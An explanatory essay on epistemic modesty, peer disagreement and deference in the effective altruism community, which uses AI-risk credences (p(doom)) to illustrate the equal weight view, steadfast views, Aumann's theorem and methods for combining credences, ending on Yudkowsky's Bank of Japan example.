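# Epistemic modesty and deference in the effective altruism community, with examples from AI safety

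## What does it mean to be modest about your own judgment?

Epistemic modesty is the view that you should base your confidence in a claim on what experts and other people equally well placed to judge it believe, counting your own opinion as one among many. Philosophers debate this view under the heading of peer disagreement. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. The question is also a practical one for them, because many work on dangers that nobody can measure, such as AI causing human extinction or permanently taking control away from humanity.

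### A newcomer at 3%

Suppose someone new to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, reads for a few months and estimates a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The people they respect most say 25%.

Both numbers have real counterparts. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) explained the reasoning behind a low estimate while disclaiming any confidence that it was right. The 25% was the median in the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* ("x-risk" is existential risk, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence), in which 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the newcomer's estimate is lower than all of theirs. The question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking partly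 of nuclear war.

Each of these numbers is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. People in the field call their credence in an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Outsiders can easily mistake it for a measured failure rate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

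A credence also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, 1/3 is a reasonable probability for a star. But the one star you have seen only guarantees a probability of 1/6, and the probability could be as high as 4/6 if all three hidden sides have stars. Similarly, two people can both give a 25% chance of AI catastrophe and mean very different things. One may think that nearly all the evidence is in and mostly points towards safety, while the other has a little evidence for catastrophe, three times as much against it, and knows almost nothing about the rest. A newcomer who hears only "25%" can't tell which is meant.

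An epistemic peer is someone about as informed, able and unbiased as you are on the question at hand, such as another newcomer who has read the same things. An expert is better placed than a peer to answer it. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) describes the authority we grant experts as resting on their favourable relation to goods like true belief, knowledge and understanding. That relation is easy to check for a heart surgeon but not for someone who forecasts human extinction, and much of the disagreement about modesty in AI safety stems from this difficulty.

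The newcomer then talks to the others. Perhaps the 3% came from treating catastrophe as a chain in which many separate things must all go wrong. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, had a similar worry and was not so sure about proponents' reply that there are many different ways for things to go wrong. The newcomer hears that reply, finds it partly convincing, and moves from 3% to 6%. This is updating, which means changing a credence in response to evidence, in this case an argument. Then the newcomer notices that able people who know all the same arguments still say 25%, and moves to 15% without having found any new argument. This second step is also updating, since the opinions of able people are evidence too, but it is deference as well, which means adopting a belief, wholly or in part, because someone else holds it, without having checked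 their reasons.

### Two credences in one head

After that conversation, the newcomer can honestly answer "what's your p(doom)?" in two ways. The first answer, 6%, is their independent impression, which is the credence they would hold based only on the evidence and arguments they have weighed themselves. It can reflect other people's reasons if the newcomer has examined them, but not the mere fact that other people believe something. The second answer, 15%, is their all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what others believe.

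The EA Forum entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to the blog Overcoming Bias, where a commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney invited readers to suggest one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "independent impression". When Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended in 2009 that people keep these impressions separate from the beliefs they form after considering others' opinions, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the distinction was so clear. If I looked up a fact in an encyclopedia last week, is it my own impression or a belief I took from others? Hanson had a point, and few impressions of AI risk are completely independent of other people's views.

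Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found modern neural network research, gave both kinds of answer in 2024. He thought the existential threat from AI was more than 50% likely, but said he did not usually give that figure because other people thought the likelihood was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10 to 20%. The two estimates are consistent, but quoting only one of them can mislead. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and reasonably presents it as a personal estimate. A reader who sees only that quotation will not learn that his estimate was less than half as high once he had considered other people's views.

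Your independent impression is the verdict you reach from the problem itself, with other people's opinions set aside, even if you heard those opinions first. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* shows this with the example of Ash, who is on a logic team. She works out that a proposition is true, then sees that Violet, the team's best logician, has the opposite answer. Ash should now believe that Violet is probably right, but her independent impression is still that the proposition is true. If she had seen Violet's answer before starting on the problem, her first opinion would have been Violet's, but her independent impression would still be the verdict she reached from her own working. Similarly, a juror can be told to disregard a video and judge on the remaining evidence. So a newcomer who heard "25%" on the first day can still form an independent impression, though it may take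 some effort to keep the number from influencing it.

That verdict is worth keeping even for someone who is right to distrust it. If Violet is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 93% of the time when everyone votes their own answer, but only 90% when the others all copy Violet.

In practice people use these labels loosely, so a reader can't tell from the label how much an estimate defers to other people. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* describes an earlier calculation that gave an "inside view" of about 37.5% and an all-things-considered figure of 3.38%. The large drop came from correcting for biases and for factors the model had left out, not from taking account of other people's opinions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) likewise uses "all-things-considered" for its forecasters'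 final views because they combine the model's output with intuition.

The February 2026 survey also did not specify which kind of credence respondents should give, so its median of 25% may combine independent impressions with views that already rely partly on other respondents' judgments. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suspects that many machine learning researchers have no settled credence on the subject and just give a number when surveyed.

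### Weak and strong modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) set the terms of the debate within effective altruism. It separates two claims. Modesty in theory holds that facts about who believes what should, in principle, affect your credence. Modesty in practice holds that you should actually use those facts when you form beliefs. The newcomer could accept the first claim but resist the second. They might agree that the respected people's 25% is evidence, yet worry that anyone who tries to weigh opinions will end up choosing the experts they already liked, and so would do better to stick to the arguments.

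Some weak form of modesty is very hard to deny. If you think the bins go out on Thursday but see all your neighbours' bins out on Tuesday morning, you have at least a reason to doubt yourself. Lewis credits Nick Beckstead with the somewhat stronger position that you should start from the common sense of a broad elite and hesitate to depart from it without good reason. On views like these, other people's opinions influence your judgment, but your own reasoning keeps a privileged place.

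Lewis argues against giving your own judgment special weight. In the strong form of this view, something seeming true to you counts for no more than it seeming true to one other epistemic peer, and for less than an expert's opinion. As a rough procedure, he suggests finding the people best placed to answer the question and adopting their view if they converge. If they don't, he suggests having little confidence in any answer, however you read the arguments yourself.

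A weakly modest newcomer with an impression of 6% might move to 8% or 10% on hearing the others. If the newcomer instead takes a plain average of that 6% and the views of nine peers who all say 25%, the result is 23.1%. The newcomer's months of reading have then moved the result less than two percentage points from the peers' 25%, and they would move it even less if the nine were experts. Lewis defends this stronger deference mainly on grounds of accuracy, and Yudkowsky is its best-known opponent.

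Strong modesty doesn't require people to change their independent impressions. Lewis calls the independent credence "by my lights" and the adjusted one "all things considered". Lewis thinks the first is usually more useful to share, because listeners who hear only adjusted credences may count the same opinion twice. A strongly modest researcher can therefore spend years arguing that the experts are wrong while believing, all things considered, that they are probably right. Lewis concedes that most people may find this psychologically untenable.

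A person can also be deferential without being modest. Rice observes in *Epistemic deference* that a modest person tries to average the views around them, whereas a deferential person can pick one individual and follow them. If the newcomer adopts a single admired researcher's 80% estimate and ignores everyone who gives a lower one, they are being thoroughly deferential but also immodest, because they are letting one person's opinion outweigh those of many others who are equally well placed to judge.

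### Deferring to knowledge and deferring to authority

In 2022, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt further distinguished epistemic deferring from deferring to authority. Epistemic deferring means giving someone's view more weight than your own because you think they are in a position to know better, as when you take a doctor's word on a diagnosis. Deferring to authority means going along with someone because of a social contract, as when a cook's helper cuts the carrots the way the cook wants, whether or not the helper thinks that way is best.

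If the newcomer takes a job at an organisation whose plans assume a 25% risk, they can work to those plans while keeping their own credence of 6%. This is deferring to authority. Cotton-Barratt thinks there should be more of it, because large projects need people who will carry out a plan that has not fully convinced them. The danger is that deferring about what to do can turn into deferring about what to believe. A boss often does know more, so an assumption adopted for work can become a belief without anyone deciding that it should. Status adds to the danger, because a junior person may adopt a senior person's opinion partly to be accepted and tell themselves that they are deferring to better judgment.

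### Why these communities trade in estimates

Effective altruism became an organised movement around Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. The movement's charities and research centres have since directed billions of dollars. The rationalist community formed online, around Overcoming Bias and its successor LessWrong, and its members try to reason more accurately and to state their beliefs as probabilities. Many people in AI safety, a research and policy field, belong to neither group, but the overlap is considerable. For years the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk until it closed in 2024, shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism also runs the summit whose attendees gave the median of 25%.

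Effective altruists had a habit of deference before most of them gave much thought to AI. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, links this habit to GiveWell, which evaluates charities full-time so that donors don't have to. Joey also reports that highly involved members often still defer when choosing a cause or career. Deferring to GiveWell makes good sense, and a donor with doubts can read the trials behind a recommendation. There are no comparable trials for human extinction, and Lohn concedes that, with so little empirical evidence, subjective expert judgment may be the best evidence available on catastrophic AI risk.

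Funders have to decide on grants and researchers have to choose what to spend their careers on, even though each choice depends on several questions that could take years to study properly. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests picking one such question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now. But *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detail behind it, so they can't update it correctly when new evidence arrives. If a new result in AI research makes catastrophe look less likely, someone who worked out for themselves that there was a 25% chance of catastrophe knows which step of the reasoning to revise, but someone who adopted that estimate has to wait and see whether their source revises it.

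### Your own circle and everyone else

So far the newcomer has looked only at people they respect, most of whom already work on the problem. Anyone who concluded that AI was not very dangerous probably went into other work. The organisers of the February 2026 survey acknowledged that their sample likely leaned towards people who had already decided that existential risks deserve dedicated work.

Outside that circle the numbers are lower. When AI researchers in 2023 gave their probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years, the median was 5%. Lohn cites a study in which the median superforecaster, a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions, put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. That question was narrower, which accounts for some of the gap. But the doubts extend beyond the numbers: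 research on catastrophic risk and on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend often meets with scepticism even from experts, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

For a newcomer whose independent impression is 6%, deferring to respected colleagues would raise the estimate, while deferring to the wider body of AI researchers and forecasters would lower it. Either change would feel like humility. Lewis described this problem in 2017, when he complained that effective altruists and rationalists were too ready to overrule outside experts and, at the same time, close to fawning towards a few of their own thought leaders. Someone who behaves this way defers constantly but may still hold a view that most qualified people reject.

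The larger group is not necessarily right. Lewis's own counterexample is someone in the early 1940s who asks whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful will soon be developed. Most explosives experts would have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. That person should have deferred to the physicists, because the question was really about physics. People disagree about whether p(doom) is mainly a question about machine learning, about forecasting, or about a specialism that only AI safety researchers have studied closely, and a modest person has to take some view on this before they can know whom to defer to. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. The same method would have given him a different number if he had known mostly AI safety researchers or mostly superforecasters.

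## Why might averaging your view with those of your peers make it more accurate?

Once you have identified your peers, you still need a reason to let their opinions influence yours. Lewis finds one by asking how a bystander would judge the disagreement.

### Adam, Beatrice and the bystander

Adam and Beatrice are perfect epistemic peers looking at the same tree. They argue until each knows all of the other's considerations. Adam's credence that the tree is an oak is then 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, a bystander, knows nothing about trees. He knows only their credences and that they are equally good judges, so he has no reason to favour either and settles on the average, 0.6.

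Lewis adds that over thousands of such trees Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning one way. This holds for the Brier score, a common measure of error equal to the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the tree is an oak, 0 if it isn't). If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. Either way, Oliver's error is lower than their average by 0.04, the square of half the gap between their credences. Over many trees two peers would have about the same average score, so Oliver would beat them both. On any single tree one of them will be closer to the truth than Oliver, but nobody knows in advance which one.

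Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows, so Lewis thinks they should move to 0.6 as well. Because they are peers, Adam is as likely to be wrong about the leaf shapes as Beatrice is. He may feel that she doesn't see how strong this evidence is, but she is equally puzzled that he finds it so strong. *Epistemic modesty*, a blog post written independently within days of Lewis's essay, uses the same symmetry. In its example, two equally well-placed people at 80% and 20% meet at 50% if they have no time to settle the dispute.

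Lewis argues that Adam shouldn't raise Oliver's 0.6 just because he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Adam's 0.8 already summarises everything he thinks bears on the question, including the leaves. If he moves from 0.6 to 0.7 because of them, he counts them twice, which amounts to giving his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's. If Adam suspects that he or Beatrice is biased, and knows which of them it is and by how much, he should correct for it before averaging. If he doesn't know, the bias is as likely to be his as hers.

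Averaging helps more as the group grows. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average guess is usually more accurate than almost all of the individual ones. In Lewis's simple model, the guesses scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of σ, and the average of n independent guesses is typically off by σ/√n. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Averaging cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person, so it does not reduce an error that everyone makes.

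Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the counterpart for yes-or-no questions. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, imagines 99 jurors who see the same evidence and vote without discussing it. If each has a 60% chance of being right, and their chances are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each had a 40% chance, the majority would be wrong just as often, so the theorem doesn't support trusting the majority on questions where people do worse than chance. As on Violet's logic team, the majority can do better than the group's best member only if people vote their own answers.

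Experts get more weight than peers, in proportion to how much better placed they are to judge. Lewis compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. Economists, for example, already know the argument against the minimum wage that a student fresh from an introductory class may think is decisive. Yet in a poll of 38 economists that Lewis cites, opinion was fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. If you have an argument the experts haven't heard, Lewis suggests showing it to them. If few of them change their minds, the argument was probably weaker than you thought.

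Lewis doesn't think people should always adopt the middle view, though. He imagines ideal reasoners who all hold the same correct credence, then each lose some of their information and judgment and forget what they believed. If they are all about equally impaired, the middle of their scattered opinions is their best guess at the original credence. If the less impaired ones tend to have higher credences, they should extend that trend and guess higher still.

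### Equal weight and its rivals

Adam and Beatrice follow what philosophers call the equal weight view, on which you give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, even if yours is in fact correct. Its best-known defence, Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), starts from a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch the finish. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B did.

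Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right whenever you and a peer disagreed about who won a race. After a hundred such disagreements, you could expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would conclude that you were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga thinks this conclusion would be absurd even if you really had judged the races better, because comparing your verdicts with your peer's gives you no evidence about who made the mistakes.

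The rule is more flexible than "meet in the middle". When you find that someone disagrees, your probability that you are right should be the one you would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. If the day turned very hot and you know that your friend can't think straight in the heat, you can favour your own answer. David Christensen, another philosopher sympathetic to splitting the difference, gives the example of a restaurant bill, which *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) also discusses. If you work out that each person owes $43 and your friend gets $45, you should be no more confident in your answer than in hers. But if you get $28 for a modest dinner and she gets $280, you can stick with $28, because even before doing the sum you would have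 said that if her answer struck you as insane, she had probably made the mistake.

The standard objection to giving peers' views equal weight is that it makes people spineless. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about nearly every interesting question, so you would have to suspend judgment on nearly all of them. Elga replies that we seldom have as many peers on such questions as we think. Suppose Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and what place rights have in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related matters, so she considers Beth less likely than herself to be right about abortion, however clever Beth may be. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on that question and needn't give Beth's view equal weight.

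This reply lets people keep their convictions, but as Elga acknowledges, it means in practice deferring most to advisers whose views on closely related matters resemble your own. A researcher who expects advanced AI systems to seek power could set aside a sceptic's low estimate of AI risk because the researcher thinks the sceptic is wrong about power-seeking, and the sceptic could do the same in return. Each would then be following the equal weight view while listening mostly to people who already agreed with them. Elga points out that people with less sweeping disagreements still share enough common ground to count as peers, and that the view requires much more deference than most of us show. Both points are true, but they help least where the camps are furthest apart.

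Opponents of equal weight hold steadfast views, on which you can sometimes keep your original credence, or stay close to it, after a peer disagrees. The bluntest version lets you give your own judgment extra weight simply because it is yours, and Elga's horse race counts heavily against it. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, offers subtler grounds for resistance. He agrees that if your thermometer reads 68 degrees and an equally reliable one reads 72, you aren't justified in favoring yours. He also accepts that equal weight requires an agnostic at 0.5 and an atheist at 0.1 to both move to 0.3, but he denies that splitting the difference is always the reasonable response.

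In one of Kelly's cases, you and a peer have the same evidence, but your credence in a hypothesis is 0.7 and your peer's is slightly lower. Each of you recognises that the other's credence is also perfectly reasonable, so it is unclear why either of you would have to change. A defender of the equal weight view can answer that the case is impossible, because any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Philosophers call this the uniqueness thesis. It is fairly plausible when the only options are belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, but much less plausible for credences, because it implies that anyone at 0.69 is irrational if the right credence is 0.70. The equal weight view needs credences, though, because if belief is all or nothing, there is no halfway point between an atheist and an agnostic.

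Kelly's own position is the total evidence view, that what you should believe after a disagreement depends on all your evidence, including your peer's opinion and what the original evidence supports. If the leaves do favour an oak as strongly as Adam thinks, he has responded to them correctly and Beatrice hasn't, and giving their opinions equal weight ignores that difference. Kelly also objects that, on the equal weight view, people can make irrational beliefs reasonable just by agreeing. If two people both misread weak evidence and arrive at 0.9, splitting the difference leaves them at 0.9, even though the evidence doesn't support it.

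That second objection seems to me sound against anyone who thinks only the spread of opinion matters. But the total evidence view is hard to use. Adam and Beatrice each think they have read the leaves correctly, so telling both to give the evidence its due changes neither's view. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a similar risk with steadfast views in general, where people end up deciding that those who disagree with them were only apparent peers. Kelly may be right about what the evidence supports, but Adam may still make fewer errors over a lifetime by moving towards Beatrice whenever he can't tell which of them has misread it.

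### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to greatly strengthen the case for agreement. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either gets any private information, and each updates on their own information by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose also that their resulting credences in some claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Then their credences must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence and never reveal it.

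The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that both people commonly know they are in. That set divides into parts, one for each piece of information Adam might have received. Because his credence is common knowledge, it must be 0.8 on every part, so his average over the whole set is also 0.8. By the same reasoning, Beatrice's average over that set is 0.4. But they started with the same prior, and one prior can't give two different averages over the same set, so they can't have those two credences.

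Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement, but not that people will agree on the average of their starting views. Lewis quotes an example from Hal Finney as an exception to averaging. Someone flips two coins out of sight, tells you that the first landed heads, and tells another person that the second did. You each report a probability of 1/2 that both coins are heads. If either of you had been told tails, that person would have reported zero. So you can both conclude that both coins are heads, and you both move from 1/2 to 1.

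Drawing on Aumann's theorem and the work that followed it, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree, yet people do it constantly. Different priors could explain this, but Cowen and Hanson thought that the priors that best explain ordinary disagreements are ones by which each person assumes they reason better than others, and that people disapprove of such priors when they notice them in anyone else. They concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people don't hold themselves to the standards they apply to their opponents.

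Their charge of self-favouring is reasonable, but the theorem can't show that a particular person ought to change their view. It describes two people who reason perfectly, and it leaves open what you should do when either of you doesn't. It also assumes a common prior, which is a strong assumption for a question such as human extinction, where there is no series of past cases to bring people's priors closer together. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) says the biggest open question for his own approach to combining opinions is how to handle experts who know each other's credences and still disagree.

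### Why the right sum depends on the evidence

Lewis describes splitting the difference as an approximation, and Elga says that equal weight doesn't in general mean averaging. Simple averaging can also be awkward because the result may depend on the order in which you meet your peers. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone with a credence of 0.3 who averages with each peer as she meets them. If she meets a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8, she ends up at 0.6. In the opposite order, she ends up at 0.525. Averaging all three at once gives 0.533.

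A more serious problem is that averaging can never produce more confidence than the most confident person in the group already has. Christensen imagines a doctor who works out a drug dosage and, allowing for the chance of a slip, is 97% confident in it. An equally qualified colleague does the calculation independently and is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, when a second opinion that agrees should clearly raise it. Easwaran and colleagues use the term "synergy" for the way people's opinions can support one another, so that the combined credence can be higher than any individual's.

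Their alternative is to multiply odds. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and a credence of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. By Bayes' theorem, your new odds are your old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which here measures how much likelier your peer was to report that credence if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you think that the chance of your peer reporting a credence of q is proportional to q if the claim is true, and to 1 − q if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then q/(1 − q), which is just your peer's odds. If your own credence is p, the combined credence is

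pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Two peers who each have a credence of 0.8 then have combined odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4 give combined odds of 8 to 3, or a credence of about 0.73.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. This is exactly right only when the evidence is separate. If you and your friend read the same weather report, multiplying your odds counts the report twice. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of their product, avoids this. It leaves two peers at 0.8 where they are and puts Adam and Beatrice at about 0.62, close to the plain average.

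Weatherson uses marbles to show that the right way to combine two experts' credences depends on how much evidence they share. Carmen has an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles and secretly marks one of them. She puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to an expert. She then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh random draw and shows the jar to a second expert. Each expert's credence that the marked marble is white is the proportion of white marbles in the jar they saw. Someone who hears only the two credences should multiply the odds. If Carmen replaces only some of the nine, the experts share part of their evidence, and the correct answer lies roughly between the geometric mean of the odds and their product, closer to the product the less they share.

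In another version, one expert sees twenty marbles and the other sees only ten of those twenty, still including the marked one. The second expert is better informed, because there are fewer marbles that could be the marked one. You hear both credences, with the first expert's rounded to the nearest tenth, but you don't know whose is whose. In most cases you should more or less adopt whichever credence is further from one half, since a strong opinion is a sign of strong evidence. So the same pair of numbers can call for very different responses:

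| What you know about the two people's evidence | How to combine 0.8 and 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their being peers (Lewis's bystander) | Plain average | 0.60 |
| They share all of it | Geometric mean of the odds | 0.62 |
| They share about half of it | Halfway between the geometric mean and the product (Weatherson's approximation) | 0.67 |
| It is independent, and the prior is one half | Multiply the odds | 0.73 |
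| One is better informed, but you can't tell which (Weatherson's marbles) | Adopt the credence further from one half | 0.80 |

The marble example doesn't fit Adam and Beatrice, though they seem to belong near the top of the table because they have told each other all their reasons. Two rational experts who had seen the same marbles would have the same credence, whereas Adam and Beatrice read their shared evidence differently. Easwaran and colleagues model this kind of disagreement with two meteorologists who study the same data. Each is certain that the data support a probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4, and is 75% confident of having read them correctly. If one favours 0.6 and the other 0.4, their credences in rain are 0.55 and 0.45, and they should both move to 0.5. If both favour 0.6, each starts at 0.55, and learning that they agree should raise their confidence in their reading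 to 90% and their credence in rain to 0.58. Their credence can't rise above 0.6 however many colleagues agree, because agreement about what the data mean adds no new data.

People who estimate AI risk have often read much of the same material. When two researchers who know the same arguments both say 25%, their agreement is some evidence that 25% is a reasonable conclusion from those arguments, but it would be a mistake to combine their estimates as if each rested on separate evidence. Their agreement adds even less if they have also influenced how each other interprets the arguments.

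Multiplying odds has a further weakness. In its simple form it treats one half as the neutral point, so any credence below one half counts as evidence against the claim. If the newcomer from the previous section, at 6%, multiplied their odds with those of a single peer at 25%, the result would be about 2%, lower than either credence. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the odds that the two people would have started from on their shared background knowledge. A starting point of 10% gives 16%, and a starting point of 3% gives 41%. Nobody has an agreed starting point for an AI catastrophe, so the result would depend mostly on a guess. The plain average of 15.5% and the geometric mean of about 13% don't need a starting point. They are also likely to be closer to the right answer here, because the two people share so much evidence.

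### Should you be modest about modesty?

Equal weight is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson points out in an earlier paper criticising it, and philosophers disagree about it. Lewis has the impression, from friends and some reading in epistemology, that only a minority accept views like his. If he is right, a modest person who defers to the relevant experts on how to respond to disagreement should stop being modest.

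Lewis offers two replies and calls both incomplete. The first is that his opponents may be making a different claim, that you are entitled to stand firm even if doing so makes you less accurate. But then a modest person should presumably also be modest about whether accuracy is what matters. His second, more general reply is that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, including theories of how to act under moral uncertainty and Bayesian accounts of belief. Milder forms of modesty have a similar problem. Wholly steadfast views escape it most easily, but on those views your neighbours' bins would give you no reason even to reconsider which day the bins go out. Lewis therefore proposes to be modest about everything except the norms of modesty, and admits that this is inelegant.

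This is a more serious problem than inelegance, because Lewis tells amateurs that their confident views on macroeconomics or free will deserve little weight when experts are divided, then exempts his own view on a question where experts are just as divided. The post *Epistemic modesty* describes a related regress but doesn't resolve it. If you lower your confidence because your reasoning might be flawed, the reasoning behind that adjustment might be flawed too, and so on, until you believe very little.

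Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010, arguing that a rule for forming beliefs is inconsistent if following it means distrusting it. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds the exemption hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest. Two randomly chosen philosophers are likely to disagree on about half of the hundred questions in a large 2020 survey of the profession. Anyone confident of being right on most of them must think they are very lucky or exceptionally talented. The thinking that leads people to a theory of rational belief is no more reliable than the thinking that leads them to their other philosophical views, so it is unclear why it would deserve special trust.

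Christensen solves this by dropping the exemption and accepting the consequence. His example is Modini, a philosophy student who forms her beliefs modestly. She is 95% confident in one answer to a well-known puzzle in decision theory, and drops to 75% when she learns that many specialists reject it. She then meets some senior students who insist that rational people follow their own judgment and ignore evidence of their own fallibility. Modini has good reason to think these students know more philosophy than she does, so she modestly comes to believe that they are probably right about rationality. But she continues to form her beliefs modestly, so she now holds beliefs that she thinks are irrational.

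Many philosophers think nobody can rationally be in that position. An appealing defence is that Modini expects her modest credences to be more accurate, and would rather be right than rational. Christensen used to defend such cases this way but now thinks the defence is too narrow, because people can also be modest about what accuracy is. Suppose the senior students persuade her to measure error by plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance. By her own estimate, a credence of 0.75 then has an expected error of 0.375, while a credence of 0.95 has one of only 0.275, so the overconfident answer looks more accurate. Lewis's argument also depends on the choice of measure. Measured by plain distance, Oliver's error on the oak tree is exactly the average of Adam's and Beatrice's, so splitting the difference makes him no more accurate than they are on average. There are good reasons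 to prefer the squared measure. For example, plain distance would favour complete certainty of heads on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. But a modest believer might not know those reasons or might defer to someone who rejects them.

So Christensen looks for a simpler explanation. If you do a calculation and then learn that you are short of oxygen, and that people in that state feel clear-headed but get such sums right only about one time in six, you should become much less confident in your answer. You don't need a theory of accuracy to see why. Evidence that a belief is irrational normally calls for revising it because it is also evidence that your thinking has gone wrong in a similar way. The senior students' complaint that Modini's beliefs aren't authentically her own gives her no such evidence, so she can accept their theory of rationality and still have no reason to revise her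 credence about the puzzle.

If Christensen is right, Lewis doesn't need his exemption. The objection shows that a modest person may have to give up confidence in modesty as a theory, but it gives them no reason to stop taking other people's opinions into account. The newcomer could keep averaging their view with those of their peers while suspecting that this isn't what rationality requires, since so many philosophers say it isn't.

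## When is it reasonable to trust your own reasoning over the experts?

Two people who judge trees equally well can reasonably split the difference when they disagree, but this makes less sense if one of them has no reason to care what kind of tree it is. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that institutions make predictable mistakes where nobody gains by correcting them, and that an outsider can sometimes see such a mistake and be right to trust their own judgment about it. He calls the opposing view "modest epistemology", and uses the phrase for a wider family of positions than Lewis's strong version. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, a commenter worried that readers would take the phrase to mean only that version.

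### Stock prices and the Bank of Japan

A $20 bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or stuck down, because thousands of people have had the chance to take it. Yudkowsky thinks the short-term prices of heavily traded shares are like the station floor, and about these he is at least as modest as Lewis. Investment firms pay very clever people to find pricing errors, and anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the price. Traders also learn quickly whether they were right. So if you become convinced that Microsoft's shares will rise 5% in the next two months, you should doubt your reasoning even if you can't find the flaw.

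Yudkowsky's example of the opposite is the Bank of Japan. In a draft paper he had called Japan's monetary policy deranged, meaning roughly that the bank was creating too little money. A careful friend, whom the book calls John, asked how he could claim to know this. Macroeconomists have little data and a poor record of prediction, Japan's ageing population might explain its slump, and John had caught Yudkowsky in mistakes before.

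Yudkowsky answers by asking who would have gained from fixing the error. Only the Bank of Japan controls the country's money supply, and its governors get no bonus when the economy grows. Outsiders who see the mistake can't make money from it, because share prices already reflect the bad policy. A mistake costing trillions of dollars could therefore last for years without anyone passing up an easy profit. This removes the presumption that the bank must have had good reasons, though it doesn't prove that the bank was wrong. A fairly ordinary argument can then be enough to justify disagreeing with it. Yudkowsky's argument was that economics bloggers with good records of prediction had criticised the policy, and that their reasoning seemed sound to him.

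Less than a month after the exchange with John, the bank set out to double the money supply under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3% in real terms, and he takes this as confirmation.

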